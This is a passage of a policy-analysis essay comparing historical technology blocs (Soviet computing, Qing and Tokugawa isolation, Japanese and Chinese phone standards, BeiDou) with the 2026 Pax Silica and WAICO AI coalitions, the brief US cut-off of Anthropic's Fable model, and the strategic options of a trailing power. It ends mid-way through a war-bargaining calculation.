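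By then Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland had joined the project through Comecon, the Soviet-led economic organisation. The project's main goal was to shorten the lag behind the West, according to Inventing Europe's *The unified computer system*. The work involved 20,000 scientists and engineers and 300,000 technicians and workers at 70 plants. The first of the new computers, known as Ryad, passed its tests in 1971.

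Copying did not close the gap. The bloc installed both its first and its second family of Ryad computers seven to eight years after IBM's originals, according to the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985). The CIA would have added about four years to allow for quality, price and the number of machines produced. It estimated the American lead separately for each kind of technology:

| Technology | American lead in 1985 |
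|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 years |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 years |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 years |
| Mainframes | 7–8 years |
| Supercomputers | At least 9 years |
| Magnetic disks | About 10 years |

The overall range of estimates had hardly changed. When Washington blocked the sale of a $13 million computer to Moscow in 1977, Time reported that Western experts put the Soviet lag at three to ten years. The Soviet bloc stayed roughly the same distance behind, like the follower in Gan's model.

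The gap in quantity was far larger. The CIA suspected that the Soviet Union made between a hundredth and a thousandth as many microprocessors as the non-communist world, which shipped over 60 million in 1983. In 1987 the Soviet Union produced 51,000 personal computers, compared with nearly 8.7 million in the United States.

### Who kept the two sides apart?

The Western half of the barrier was CoCom, a committee the United States and its allies set up in 1949 to coordinate their export controls. It made decisions by consensus and left enforcement to each government. CoCom and separate American rules kept the Soviet Union from buying the equipment it needed to mass-produce integrated circuits. In 1985 the Soviet government wanted to buy a complete Western factory for personal computers, and CoCom's restrictions were a major obstacle, according to the CIA's *The Soviet Computer Literacy Program*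 (1985).

The Soviet government also helped keep its computer industry separate from the West's. It could have imported many more personal computers, but it was short of Western currency and feared that imports would hold back its own industry. The Chinese government keeps its companies off Nvidia's chips today partly out of a similar concern for its own industry.

The Soviet bloc acquired Western designs and software much more easily than production skills. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) concluded that IBM's technical documents, some public and some confidential, had helped the bloc's engineers more than captured machines had. An unmodified IBM operating system ran without trouble on an East German Ryad computer, although Hungarian engineers failed to get an IBM program to run on a Soviet one. By 1985 the bloc was using most of the system software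 IBM had released before 1978. *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a National Academies panel report, found that the Soviet Union and its allies were still diverting Western technology in 1990. This looks like an early version of the asymmetric split García-Herrero describes in AI, in which hardware divides into separate blocs but models do not.

It is hard to tell how much of the lag CoCom caused. The CIA's 1985 report lists nine reasons for the lag, and export controls aren't among them. Soviet managers had to meet production quotas and gained little by taking risks. Secrecy stopped institutes from learning what others had already tried, and officials worried that computers would weaken their control over information. Przhijalkovskiy adds that the defence ministry supervised the designs. It bought no more than a fifth of the computers, but its requirements made all of them heavier and more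 expensive.

A bloc can gain little from buying equipment alone. In 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory that the Soviet Union had bought for Yerevan to make plated-wire memory, a durable kind of computer memory suited to military use. The company stopped making the product that year. In its first 18 months the factory made less than 5% of its planned output, apparently because Soviet metals were of poor quality.

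The CIA thought that buying complete factories could narrow particular gaps for a while, so export controls probably had some effect. But other blocs may do better under export controls than the Soviet bloc did. Unlike Soviet computer plants, Chinese AI companies compete with one another and sell to customers who can go elsewhere.

### Did falling behind end the Soviet bloc?

The Soviet bloc was years behind in computing when the first Ryad machine appeared, and it held together for almost two more decades. No Eastern European government left the bloc to get better computers. But the computing gap was part of a wider decline, and historians disagree about how much that decline contributed to the end of the Cold War.

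Brooks and Wohlforth (2000), in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War*, argue that the Soviet Union's falling behind mattered a great deal. Soviet growth had been slowing since 1960 and dropped sharply in the mid-1970s. The CIA estimated that the Soviet economy peaked relative to America's in 1970, at 57% of its size, and even that figure is probably too high. The armed forces took 15–20% of Soviet output, at least four times the American share. Moscow also sent energy and raw materials to its allies in Eastern Europe, mostly in exchange for goods too poor to sell well in the West.

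Isolation became more expensive at about the same time, because Western companies had changed how they developed technology. As research grew costlier and riskier, they began to share it and to spread production across many countries, while the Soviet bloc still had to develop nearly everything by itself. In information technology and biotechnology, companies signed an average of 6.5 agreements with each other a year in 1970–75 and 271 a year in 1984–87. By many estimates, more than 90% of the alliances between companies in the 1980s were within North America, Western Europe and Japan. The alliances were concentrated in fields with military uses, such as microelectronics and aerospace.

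Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985, first looked for a solution inside the bloc, by moving technology from the defence industry into civilian factories and getting Comecon's members to produce more together. By 1987 it was clear that this wouldn't work, because the defence industry had done well only by taking the best of everything, and no Comecon country could match Western technology. Moscow then legalised foreign direct investment for the first time since the 1920s, and in December 1988 it let foreigners own up to 99% of a joint venture. Moscow also had to become less threatening to get the West to relax its export controls, so opening the economy gave it another reason to retreat abroad.

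Brooks and Wohlforth check this explanation against the Soviet hard-liners. If the retreat came from new ideas, people who disliked those ideas should have seen the situation differently. Many of them saw it much as Gorbachev did. Marshal Dmitry Yazov, who joined the attempted coup against Gorbachev in 1991, later said that the Soviet Union "simply lacked the power" to oppose the West. Later interviews are weak evidence, since people can adjust their memories to fit what happened. But the hard-liners wanted to blame Gorbachev for the Soviet collapse, so they had a reason to say that the Soviet Union could have opposed the West.

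English (2002), in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End*, replied that this account neglects Gorbachev and the "new thinkers" around him. He agrees that economic decline was necessary for the reforms but thinks it was far from sufficient. In his view, most Soviet leaders had stopped caring much about their country's relative position by the late 1960s and would have muddled through indefinitely. The reformers' ideas were also older than the crisis. According to America's *Rethinking New Thinking*, a review of his work, English traces them to research institutes founded in the 1950s and 1960s.

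In *From Old Thinking to New Thinking in Qualitative Research* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth replied that they had never called retreat inevitable. They had argued only that decline made it the most likely response, and they said English hadn't stated how likely he thought the alternatives were. So the two sides disagree less than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both think that decline created the pressure, and that Gorbachev found economic necessity the best argument to use on sceptics.

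Economic decline alone does not easily explain the timing of Gorbachev's reforms. According to *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* (Trachtenberg, 2014), Soviet leaders had known about their economic problem since the late 1960s. The historian Mark Kramer found Politburo records from 1980 full of worry about Soviet decline, but he doubted that any earlier Soviet leader would have considered Gorbachev's liberal reforms.

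Trachtenberg thinks instead that the pressure had begun to work before Gorbachev. In December 1981 the Politburo decided not to send troops to Poland. Yuri Andropov, who became leader the following year, said the Soviet Union should stay out even if the opposition movement Solidarity took over, partly because of Western economic sanctions.

Even if Trachtenberg is right, more than a decade passed between the leaders' recognition of the problem and that decision, and the bloc then lasted most of another decade. The pressure also came through military spending, subsidies and slow growth, for which poor computers were only partly responsible. Brooks and Wohlforth believe that Gorbachev would happily have kept Eastern Europe if its citizens hadn't organised against their governments.

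Those governments fell in 1989. From January 1991, Comecon's members traded with each other in Western currencies at world prices, which removed much of the reason to buy one another's computers. Comecon dissolved that June, the Soviet Union that December, and CoCom in March 1994. Western technology flowed in after the political change.

Nuclear weapons probably gave Moscow more time, since nobody could force it to open up. Brooks and Wohlforth think the weapons also made retreat feel safer. Craig (2012) argues in *The end of the cold war and soviet collapse* that any explanation of the Soviet collapse must put nuclear weapons at its centre.

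### When the leader used force

China's Qing dynasty and Japan's Tokugawa shoguns had no such protection. From 1757 the Qing court confined European sea trade to the port of Guangzhou, where foreigners had to deal with licensed merchants. In 1793 the British envoy Lord Macartney brought the emperor clocks, scientific instruments and guns, and asked for more ports. The emperor replied that China did not need British manufactures, and the restrictions lasted another half-century.

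The separate technology blocs ended with the First Opium War of 1839–42, which began after Chinese officials destroyed British merchants' opium. Britain's steamships could tow warships up rivers against the current, and Chinese war junks could do little to stop them. China had to open five ports, and then more after a second war in 1856–60.

Japan had limited its Western trade to Dutch merchants on a small island at Nagasaki since 1641. The Dutch brought news of China's defeat, and in 1842 the shogun's government withdrew a standing order to fire on foreign ships. In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived near Edo, now Tokyo, with four American warships, and said he would return for an answer. When he came back with a larger fleet early the next year, Japan agreed without a battle to open two ports. It accepted wider trade in 1858.

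In both cases a military lead opened ports that better manufactures had not. But an open port didn't guarantee that the country would adopt the leader's technology. When British merchants opened a railway near Shanghai in 1876, Chinese officials bought it and tore it up the following year. Japan opened its first railway in 1872 and industrialised quickly afterwards.

The treaties also took away both countries' right to set their own tariffs, Japan's until 1911 and China's until about 1930. Japan's new rulers set out to make the country strong enough to change them, and by 1905 it had defeated Russia in a war. Force ended Japan's isolation within months, but it also led Japan to become a rival to the Western powers.

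### Two phone systems that gave way

Japan's separate mobile-phone system began well ahead of the rest of the world. In 1993 the operator NTT DoCoMo launched a digital network standard that no other country adopted. DoCoMo's i-mode service let people send email and read the news on their phones in 1999, eight years before the first iPhone. By 2004 customers could use their phones to pay in shops. The system fell behind only when Apple and Google attracted software developers worldwide, while Japanese manufacturers kept designing phones for Japan's networks.

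Japan's mobile operators, rather than any law, kept its phone market separate. They decided what features phones should have, ordered the phones mostly from Japanese manufacturers and sold them to their own subscribers. SoftBank, the smallest of the three main operators, broke with this practice in 2008 by selling the iPhone to win customers from the other two. KDDI followed in 2011. DoCoMo held out until 2013 and lost customers in the meantime. NEC and Panasonic gave up on smartphones for Japanese consumers the same year.

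One defector was enough because customers were free to follow it. A bloc of countries has the same weakness if members can buy from outside it and gain an advantage over those that don't.

The Chinese government backed a separate phone standard, TD-SCDMA. Datang, a Chinese company, developed it with help from Siemens, and the International Telecommunication Union accepted it in 2000 as one of several standards for third-generation (3G) networks. It matured slowly, so the government issued no 3G licences until January 2009, more than seven years after Japan's first 3G network opened. The government then made China Mobile, the country's strongest operator, use TD-SCDMA, and let two weaker companies use foreign standards. Few good phones and no iPhones worked with TD-SCDMA.

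The split lasted about five years. In December 2013, Beijing licensed China Mobile's fourth-generation network, which used a version of LTE, a standard that companies from many countries had written together. China Mobile began selling iPhones a month later. 5G had a single world standard from the start, and Huawei was among its leading contributors.

TD-SCDMA is the best evidence among these cases that a government can decide to end a split it has protected because the technology is poor. The decision was easier because operators had to replace their equipment for the new generation anyway, and Chinese companies had learned enough to get some of their own technology into the shared standard. China could therefore join on nearly equal terms. The United States and several of its allies have since divided the equipment market again by keeping Huawei out of their 5G networks for political reasons,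 but the standard is still shared.

### Two Chinese systems that survived

GPS, the American satellite navigation system, was fully operational by 1995 and is free to anyone with a receiver. China still built its own system, BeiDou. It started the programme in 1994, launched the first satellites in 2000 and completed worldwide coverage in 2020, 25 years after GPS.

China built its own satellite navigation system, BeiDou, mainly because the American military controls GPS. A retired Chinese officer later claimed that missiles had gone astray during the Taiwan crisis of 1996 because Washington cut off the signal, though nobody has confirmed this. China joined the European system, Galileo, as a partner in 2003, but the relationship deteriorated.

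BeiDou never had to win customers from GPS, because the Chinese state paid for the satellites and most modern phones pick up signals from both systems. It gives China independence with almost no fragmentation. AI models could coexist similarly, because a company can send one task to an American model and the next to a Chinese one. This is harder with chips, because switching between them means rewriting code.

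China's internet platforms depend much more on keeping their rivals out. Beijing blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009. In 2010 Google, which had about a third of the Chinese search market, stopped censoring its results and moved its Chinese service to Hong Kong. The authorities later blocked that too. Baidu took over most of the searches. Tencent launched WeChat in 2011 and never had to compete with Facebook on equal terms in China.

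It is hard to say how far behind these companies were. Google's search engine was probably better than Baidu's, especially for foreign material. But Alibaba had already beaten eBay in China by 2006 without a ban, and the Chinese company ByteDance's TikTok later won a huge audience in the West. A home market of hundreds of millions of users gave the protected companies ample opportunity to improve, and network effects then helped them. A smaller country that blocked the same American sites would have had less to replace them with.

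### Does a technical gap end a protected split?

| Case | How far behind | Who kept it separate | How long it lasted | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet bloc computing | 3 to over 10 years | CoCom and Moscow | About 40 years | Fall of the communist governments |
| Qing China | Decades, in industry and weapons | The imperial court | 85 years | War |
| Tokugawa Japan | Decades, in industry and weapons | The shogun's government | Over 200 years | Threat of war |
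| Japanese phones | Ahead at first, then behind | Phone operators | About 15 years | Competition in an open market |
| TD-SCDMA | About 7 years late | The Chinese government | About 5 years | A shared standard |
| BeiDou | 25 years late | The Chinese state, which funds it | Since 2000 | Still operating |
| Chinese internet platforms | Varied | The Chinese government | Since 2009 | Still separate |

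In most of these cases, a technical gap alone did not end a split that a government wanted to keep. The Soviet bloc lasted for decades despite being many years behind. Japanese phones, however, lost their market within five years of the iPhone's arrival because no government protected them.

This pattern is partly true by definition, though, because protection ends when a market opens or a new government abandons it. Claim B depends on whether falling behind makes governments *choose* to stop protecting their own technology. TD-SCDMA suggests that it can when stopping is easy. In the Soviet case, falling behind seems to have contributed, but only after a long delay and alongside many other causes.

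Brazil's experience would make the pattern look weaker. In 1984 it passed a law that reserved its market for small computers for Brazilian companies for eight years. Local machines were expensive and outdated, smuggling was profitable, and companies that needed computers complained. The United States also threatened trade sanctions. In 1991 Brazil decided not to renew the protection, which expired the following year without a war or a revolution. Brazil needed the American market and had no military reason to keep the protection, so it may be a better guide than the Soviet Union to how third countries would behave.

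Seven cases are also very few, and they aren't independent. Three involve the same Chinese government, and Japan's rulers gave way to Perry partly because they knew what had happened to China. The selection probably favours splits that lasted, because historians write little about a country that plans its own computer industry and gives up two years later. BeiDou and the Chinese platforms could still fail.

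Lags measured in years are also hard to compare between AI and older technologies. If computer performance doubled every two years, a seven-year lag meant that American computers were about 11 times as powerful as Soviet ones. If AI capability doubled every four months, a 14-month lag would produce the same gap. The Soviet bloc could tolerate this gap in the 1970s because most of its factories and offices hardly used computers. A country that relied on AI for most of its work would lose far more.

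## Which way are the countries between the two blocs moving?

Pax Silica and WAICO have more than 60 signatories between them, and Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both. The world is less divided into two camps than this suggests, because governments have given up very little to join either coalition, and many still buy from the other side, do research with it or negotiate with it.

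### Two coalitions that ask for little

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 with seven signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026) counted 25 by August 2026. Other counts range from 24 to 26, probably depending on whether they include the European Union and Taiwan. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* lists those two separately from the 24 member countries.

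Members promise in a non-binding declaration to cooperate on the supply of chips, minerals and energy, and in return they get access to joint investment projects. Bean reports that critics find the coalition unfocused and too centred on the United States, and object that it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

At a second summit in June 2026, 35 governments signed a looser document, the AI Opportunity Statement, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. The signatories use verbs such as "support", "seek" and "aspire", and don't commit to any sum of money or deadline. They hope to expand access to computing power and might export AI packages together. They also favour "trusted" AI models, both open and closed. A government could take "trusted" to exclude Chinese models, but the statement doesn't mention China or forbid anyone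 to join another group.

WAICO has a firmer legal basis. Representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026). SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* records that eight more countries soon followed, including Vietnam and Iran. The total had reached 38 by November. Most are in Asia, Africa and Latin America, and no member of the G7 or the EU has joined.

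WAICO deals only with civilian AI, according to an article-by-article reading of its treaty by Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law. Its main tasks are to match members that need AI with members that can supply it, train people, encourage open-source development, and bring members' rules and technical standards closer together. China has promised to train 5,000 people, according to Vision IAS's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) Launched* (2026).

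WAICO's council makes decisions by consensus or, if that fails, by a two-thirds vote, and two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 signatories ratified the treaty and only the required 26 attended, 18 members could vote through a technical standard that suited Chinese companies. But WAICO's listed functions don't include making anyone use it.

The treaty takes effect once three countries have ratified it. China ratified first, Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported in November. Russia's acceptance took effect on 26 November, according to the Russian business site Klerk.ru. WAICO can start work once one more country ratifies, though Magliveras warns that an organization with only three members would defeat its own purpose.

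| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | 7 countries, December 2025 | 29 countries, July 2026 |
| Signatories by late 2026 | About 25 | 38 |
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty |
| What members get | Joint investment projects | Training, help finding suppliers, a say in common standards |
| What members owe | Cooperation, in general terms | Annual dues, and a year's notice to leave |
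| Who can join | Countries that Washington trusts | Any state |

The United States can enforce its wishes through its export law with or without Pax Silica, and membership doesn't exempt a country from that law. The Commerce Department's November 2026 rule on chip exports treats Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica, no better than WAICO members such as Malaysia and Brazil.

### Washington asks its partners to choose

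The American position hardened during 2026. When Pax Silica began, the State Department described it as "not about isolating others", The Tribune reported. Links' *Pax Silica* reports that Jacob Helberg, the department's under secretary for economic affairs, later told a Singaporean newspaper that the coalition did not aim to ringfence a supply chain against China.

By August the department had drafted a letter to all 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. Reuters saw the draft and described it in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, published in The Straits Times. The officials wrote that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing" and that a country could not belong to both Pax Silica and "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. They didn't name China, but they clearly meant WAICO.

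It is doubtful that Singapore received a letter of this kind in August, although Caixin Global reported that it did, three months after American officials had assured it that joining Pax Silica implied no such choice. The draft Reuters saw was undated and wasn't addressed to Singapore in particular, and Reuters couldn't find out when Washington would send it or whether the wording would change. In September the Singaporean press was still citing the Reuters report that Washington was preparing the letter.

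In October, the State Department said publicly that countries could not be trusted partners while "substantively engaging" in initiatives that advanced a competing vision (Associated Press, in Fortune's *As the US and China divide the world into AI blocs*, 2026). This test is softer than the draft's, because a country could belong to WAICO without doing much there. It would also let Washington keep Kazakhstan as a partner, which was still in both coalitions in November.

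Expulsion from Pax Silica would do a country little harm unless it also lost chips or investment. Washington also has reason to hesitate before expelling these countries, since it wants minerals that some of them mine. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press that Beijing has been more welcoming because it has to win over third countries to build a coalition, whereas Washington already has powerful allies. He thinks this gives power to the "swing countries" in between.

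### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model: Claude Fable 5 for the public, and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of cybersecurity partners. Three days later, the US government ordered the company to cut off foreigners' access to both, including that of its own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Americans lost access too because the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its older models kept working.

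The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first time American export-control powers were known to have been used this way on an AI model. The government acted after Amazon researchers got around Fable's safeguards and had it find flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), later tests by the company showed that several less capable models, including Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. If that is right, the order kept foreigners from a capability they could already get by downloading a Chinese model.

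Washington lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had spent the time making sure Fable was in "alignment" with American interests, Fortune (2026) reported. Americans got access to the more powerful version, Mythos 5, first. The government approved it for a set of American organizations on 26 June, and four days later Anthropic was still working with officials on access for its international partners. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

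European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said emergency measures should "not be discriminatory against partners", according to Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026). He also said the episode showed again why Europe needed to strengthen its technological sovereignty, according to Techzine's *EU investigates control directive of Anthropic AI models*.

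On 25 June, while Fable was still switched off, the Commission signed the Pax Silica Declaration for the whole EU. At that week's summit in Washington, Helberg defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing advanced models, saying it protected partners from attack. The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports that he did not answer questions about Anthropic.

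The timing doesn't fit well with the expectation that a cut-off drives countries away, but Europeans may still have been afraid. A government that has just learned how exposed it is may want better relations with its supplier while it looks for alternatives, and the Commission seems to be trying to do both.

### Europe joins and builds

The European Commission presented its signing of the Pax Silica declaration as part of its plan for greater independence. Its *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) links the signing to the Technological Sovereignty Package, a set of proposals from earlier that month, including a second law to support European chipmaking.

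European AI investment is harder to reconcile with independence. In *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, Yurieva puts the EU's InvestAI initiative at €200 billion and expects investment in European data centres to total €176 billion by 2031. But non-European companies own much of what is being built. At Sines in Portugal, Microsoft and the British company Nscale are building one of the largest sites. In 2025, European private equity and venture capital firms invested $6.8 billion in European AI companies and $6.2 billion in American ones.

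European researchers disagreed about how to respond to the loss of Fable. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Konrad Rieck of TU Berlin argues that Europe must develop and run its own capable models because Washington can switch off American ones at any time. Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich wants an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chip design. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute thinks Europe couldn't compete with models like Fable. He would instead secure access through contracts tied to investment in data centres and backed by threats over trade.

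Röttger is probably right about the next few years. Jonas Geiping of the ELLIS Institute Tübingen points out that France's Mistral has fallen far behind and that Europe lacks large data centres and the power to run them. But a contract with Anthropic alone would not have helped in June, because the company had to obey its government. Röttger's plan depends on the trade threats, and the EU has never used its law against economic coercion.

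Thorsten Holz of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy sets a more modest goal of keeping critical technology working during a conflict. For that, Europe would need a decent model running on chips it controls, but not a frontier model.

In October, China invited the European Commission to join WAICO, according to the Azerbaijani news site Zerkalo, which cited the Brussels outlet Rapporteur. The Commission told national experts about the offer, and no EU country had joined by then.

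### Kazakhstan, Singapore and the Emirates

Kazakhstan has gone furthest in dealing with both sides. Its AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, joined Pax Silica in Washington in June 2026 and signed the WAICO treaty in Shanghai three weeks later. The country has 21 million people, large deposits of critical minerals and cheap electricity, so both powers have reasons to court it. Its government has signed a deal involving Nvidia, worth up to $10 billion, for a "data center valley". Chinese companies invested a record $2.8 billion in Kazakhstan in 2025.

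Kazakhstan's government hoped that Pax Silica would bring investment, technology transfer and high-tech manufacturing, according to Outlook India's *US To Tell Partners To Pick Sides In AI Race With China*. It wants WAICO to give it a voice in setting standards. "Everyone is hedging," the former Kazakh diplomat Dana Masalimova told the Associated Press, though she also thinks the country is in a very precarious spot. It gains from both powers only as long as both tolerate the arrangement. In this way it resembles the "connector" countries in Toledo and Montes-Rojas's model, which do best when the split is moderate.

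Singapore has been more cautious. It helped found Pax Silica, and on 9 September 2026 it was still considering an invitation to join WAICO. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, told Parliament that comparing the two groups one to one was not very meaningful. She said Singapore's overall relationship with each partner mattered more, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc*.

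Singapore's neighbours are also divided. The Philippines is in Pax Silica, while seven other members of ASEAN, the Southeast Asian association, have signed the WAICO treaty. The Straits Times, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that Chinese officials had lobbied ASEAN governments heavily and offered "exclusive privileges" to those that backed their plan.

The United Arab Emirates has moved much closer to Washington. It signed the AI Opportunity Statement in June, according to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit*. Bahrain and Qatar also signed. The UAE has also offered a way to monitor American chips, which no other country in these examples has done. MENA Startup Digest's *UAE, Qatar, and Bahrain Sign Key US-Led Pact* describes a proposed system that would let partners verify where the chips are, who controls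 them and whether their use is authorized. It would track use continuously instead of relying on periodic audits. The Abu Dhabi company G42 had announced the underlying framework, designed for Pax Silica's requirements, in February, according to Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026).

The Emirates would be accepting close supervision in return for chips, and this seems to be working. Washington has relaxed its chip curbs on the country, though apparently as thanks for its support in the Iran conflict, according to a headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. The Emirates also had more to lose than most countries. Clayton and colleagues estimate that a cut-off by the American coalition would hurt Emirati producers far more than those of Brazil, which joined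 WAICO.

### Research ties point in other directions

Research ties change more slowly than diplomatic signatures, which are recent and easy to give. *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research* (Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel, 2026) examines about two million AI papers from 1990 to 2021 to measure which countries' researchers worked together and cited each other.

Raw counts of joint papers can be misleading, because countries that publish a lot have many joint papers with everyone. In 2021, France wrote 198 AI papers with Italy and 52 with Tunisia, but these made up 5% of Italy's international collaborations and 15% of Tunisia's. Gallo and colleagues therefore measured how far real ties were above or below those in random networks where each country kept its overall level of collaboration.

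By this measure, China and the United States have been moving apart since 2000, even though they publish more papers together. Other countries have moved in different directions. The table compares the direction of each country's research ties with the coalition it belongs to now, directly or through the EU.

| Research ties, 2000–2021 | Countries | Coalition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Towards the US, away from China | Britain, Germany | Pax Silica |
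| Towards both | France, Italy, Netherlands, Japan, Israel | Pax Silica |
| Towards both | Canada | Neither |
| Towards China, away from the US | India, Poland, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan | Pax Silica |

All five places whose research moved towards China and away from the United States later joined Pax Silica, the American coalition. Governments can probably join one side while their scientists grow closer to the other, since it seems unlikely that Pax Silica reversed a long trend in a year.

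The study is a limited guide to the present. Its trends end in 2021, before the United States restricted advanced chips and before either coalition existed. Its categories are also unstable, since Australia and Spain move towards both powers in one part of the analysis but only towards China in another. India still worked with the United States more than chance would predict, despite the sharp fall. China was also gaining from a much lower base. Over the last five years of the data, the United States had unusually strong ties with 46 countries and China with 17.

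The results are discouraging for a European "Airbus moment". AI research ties among the EU's most productive countries were weakening, while their ties with smaller members grew stronger.

### Could the market have more than two centres?

The London think tank Chatham House argues that both powers could lose ground to everyone else. It points to four trends from 2025 and early 2026. Governments are spending heavily on military AI, some of which will have civilian uses. AI companies are working more closely with their own countries' armed forces, which makes foreigners trust them less. Many governments want to reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers, even at a higher price. Investors worry that frontier AI is a bubble, and if it burst, demand might shift to cheaper open models that are good enough for most purposes.

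The military evidence is the most concrete. Defence start-ups in the United States and Europe raised about $7.7 billion in venture capital in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. The EU spent about €381 billion on defence that year, nearly twice as much as a decade earlier. In its main chapter, Chatham House also cites reports that Ukrainian drones and AI systems routinely outperform Western ones because Ukraine can test and change them in battle. Silicon Valley grew out of Cold War defence contracts.

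These examples show that smaller countries can succeed in applications, the top layer of the AI stack, but they offer little evidence about the layers underneath. A Ukrainian drone company may have better software than its American rivals and still depend on imported chips. American investment in defence technology is also about three times that of the European NATO countries combined. Chatham House itself puts the United States and China firmly ahead at the frontier.

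The bubble argument has held up less well, since the leading developers' revenues have grown enormously in 2026. More importantly for the collapse argument, Chatham House leaves out AGI and assumes fairly steady progress, so its case applies to a world where no one pulls far ahead.

### Attraction, fear or hedging?

Hedging best explains most of this evidence. Kazakhstan joined both coalitions, Singapore is keeping its options open, and the EU joined one while paying for its own chips and data centres. None of them has acted as if it expects one side to win soon or considers either side too dangerous to deal with.

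There is some attraction too, mostly to hardware. The Emirates would accept close monitoring to get American chips, and Kazakhstan wants to fill a valley with Nvidia's. But companies almost everywhere mix American and Chinese models, and no government in these cases has given up Chinese models to get American ones. The American lead is several years in chips and only a few months in models, so this roughly fits claim B, that a country will accept more to get the leader's technology when the gap is wider. But Huawei also has few chips to export, which leaves buyers who want large numbers without much choice, so the difference between chips and models might come from scarcity as much as from quality.

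Fear of dependence has so far led to more spending plans than departures from either bloc. The European Commission talked about sovereignty in June and signed Pax Silica eleven days later. Clayton and colleagues' model predicts that countries will protect themselves from dependence before they join a coalition, but Pax Silica is non-binding, so joining it doesn't commit them to that dependence. The EU can sign the declaration and still build its own data centres. Its decision to sign would be better evidence of which way it is moving if Washington required members to remove Chinese technology or stop subsidizing their own.

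None of this shows how countries would respond to a decisive lead, because the best public American models are only months ahead. The June cut-off left foreign customers without Fable for 19 days, but little was at stake because they still had Anthropic's older models, other American developers' models and free Chinese models that weren't far behind. If the leader were three years ahead and AI ran most of a country's hospitals, banks and power stations, the same cut-off could cause a national emergency, so the Commission's calm response in June is poor evidence of what it would do in that case.

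## What could the trailing power do other than integrate?

The argument that separate blocs will collapse treats the trailing power as a customer that eventually buys from the leader because everything else is worse. But China, the most likely trailing power, is also a state with nuclear weapons, spies and a large army. It could live with inferior AI, rush to catch up, sabotage the leader's projects, negotiate, or go to war before the gap widens.

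### Staying behind, or rushing to catch up

A trailing power can tolerate its lag more easily if the leader's AI causes trouble at home. Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, counts a country's net benefits from AI, meaning its gains minus its losses from accidents, misuse and disruption. Jackson argues that a country that is slower to reach advanced AI could still pull ahead later if it copes better with these problems. This gives the follower little hope if the leader's AI mostly works.

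China might prefer to come second. Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, raises this possibility in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. Beijing could let the Americans reach AGI first, obtain the results through espionage and try to put the technology to use faster than they do. A government with this plan would not want to damage American laboratories, because it would rely on them for its next models.

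If China could not tolerate the lag, it could launch a crash programme, as the Soviet Union did for the atomic bomb. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), a study of how governments might behave without an international agreement to restrain them, estimates that a superpower could replace foreign chip suppliers within a few years. But China would probably need longer to make competitive chips, given how far Huawei trails Nvidia.

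Stealing a finished model would be quicker. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, think China could very likely do this now if it wanted to. China would still need chips to run the model. Haste is also dangerous. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy work at OpenAI, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that competition already makes AI companies cut corners on safety, and that the consequences will get worse as the systems become more capable.

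### Why a weakening state might attack

War is puzzling because it destroys things that both sides want. They could usually do better by dividing the stakes according to their strength without fighting. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why they sometimes fail to do this. They may misjudge each other's strength or resolve, since both have reasons to bluff. Or they may face a commitment problem, in which a state that is about to become stronger can't bind itself to be generous later.

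Suppose a leader and a follower are in a dispute over something worth 1 in total, spread over this year and all later years. The winner of a war would take everything. The follower has a 50% chance of winning now but only a 20% chance from next year on. War would reduce its payoff by 0.1. Its annual discount factor is 0.9, so this year accounts for 0.1 of the total value and all later years for 0.9.

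- Fighting now is worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to the follower.
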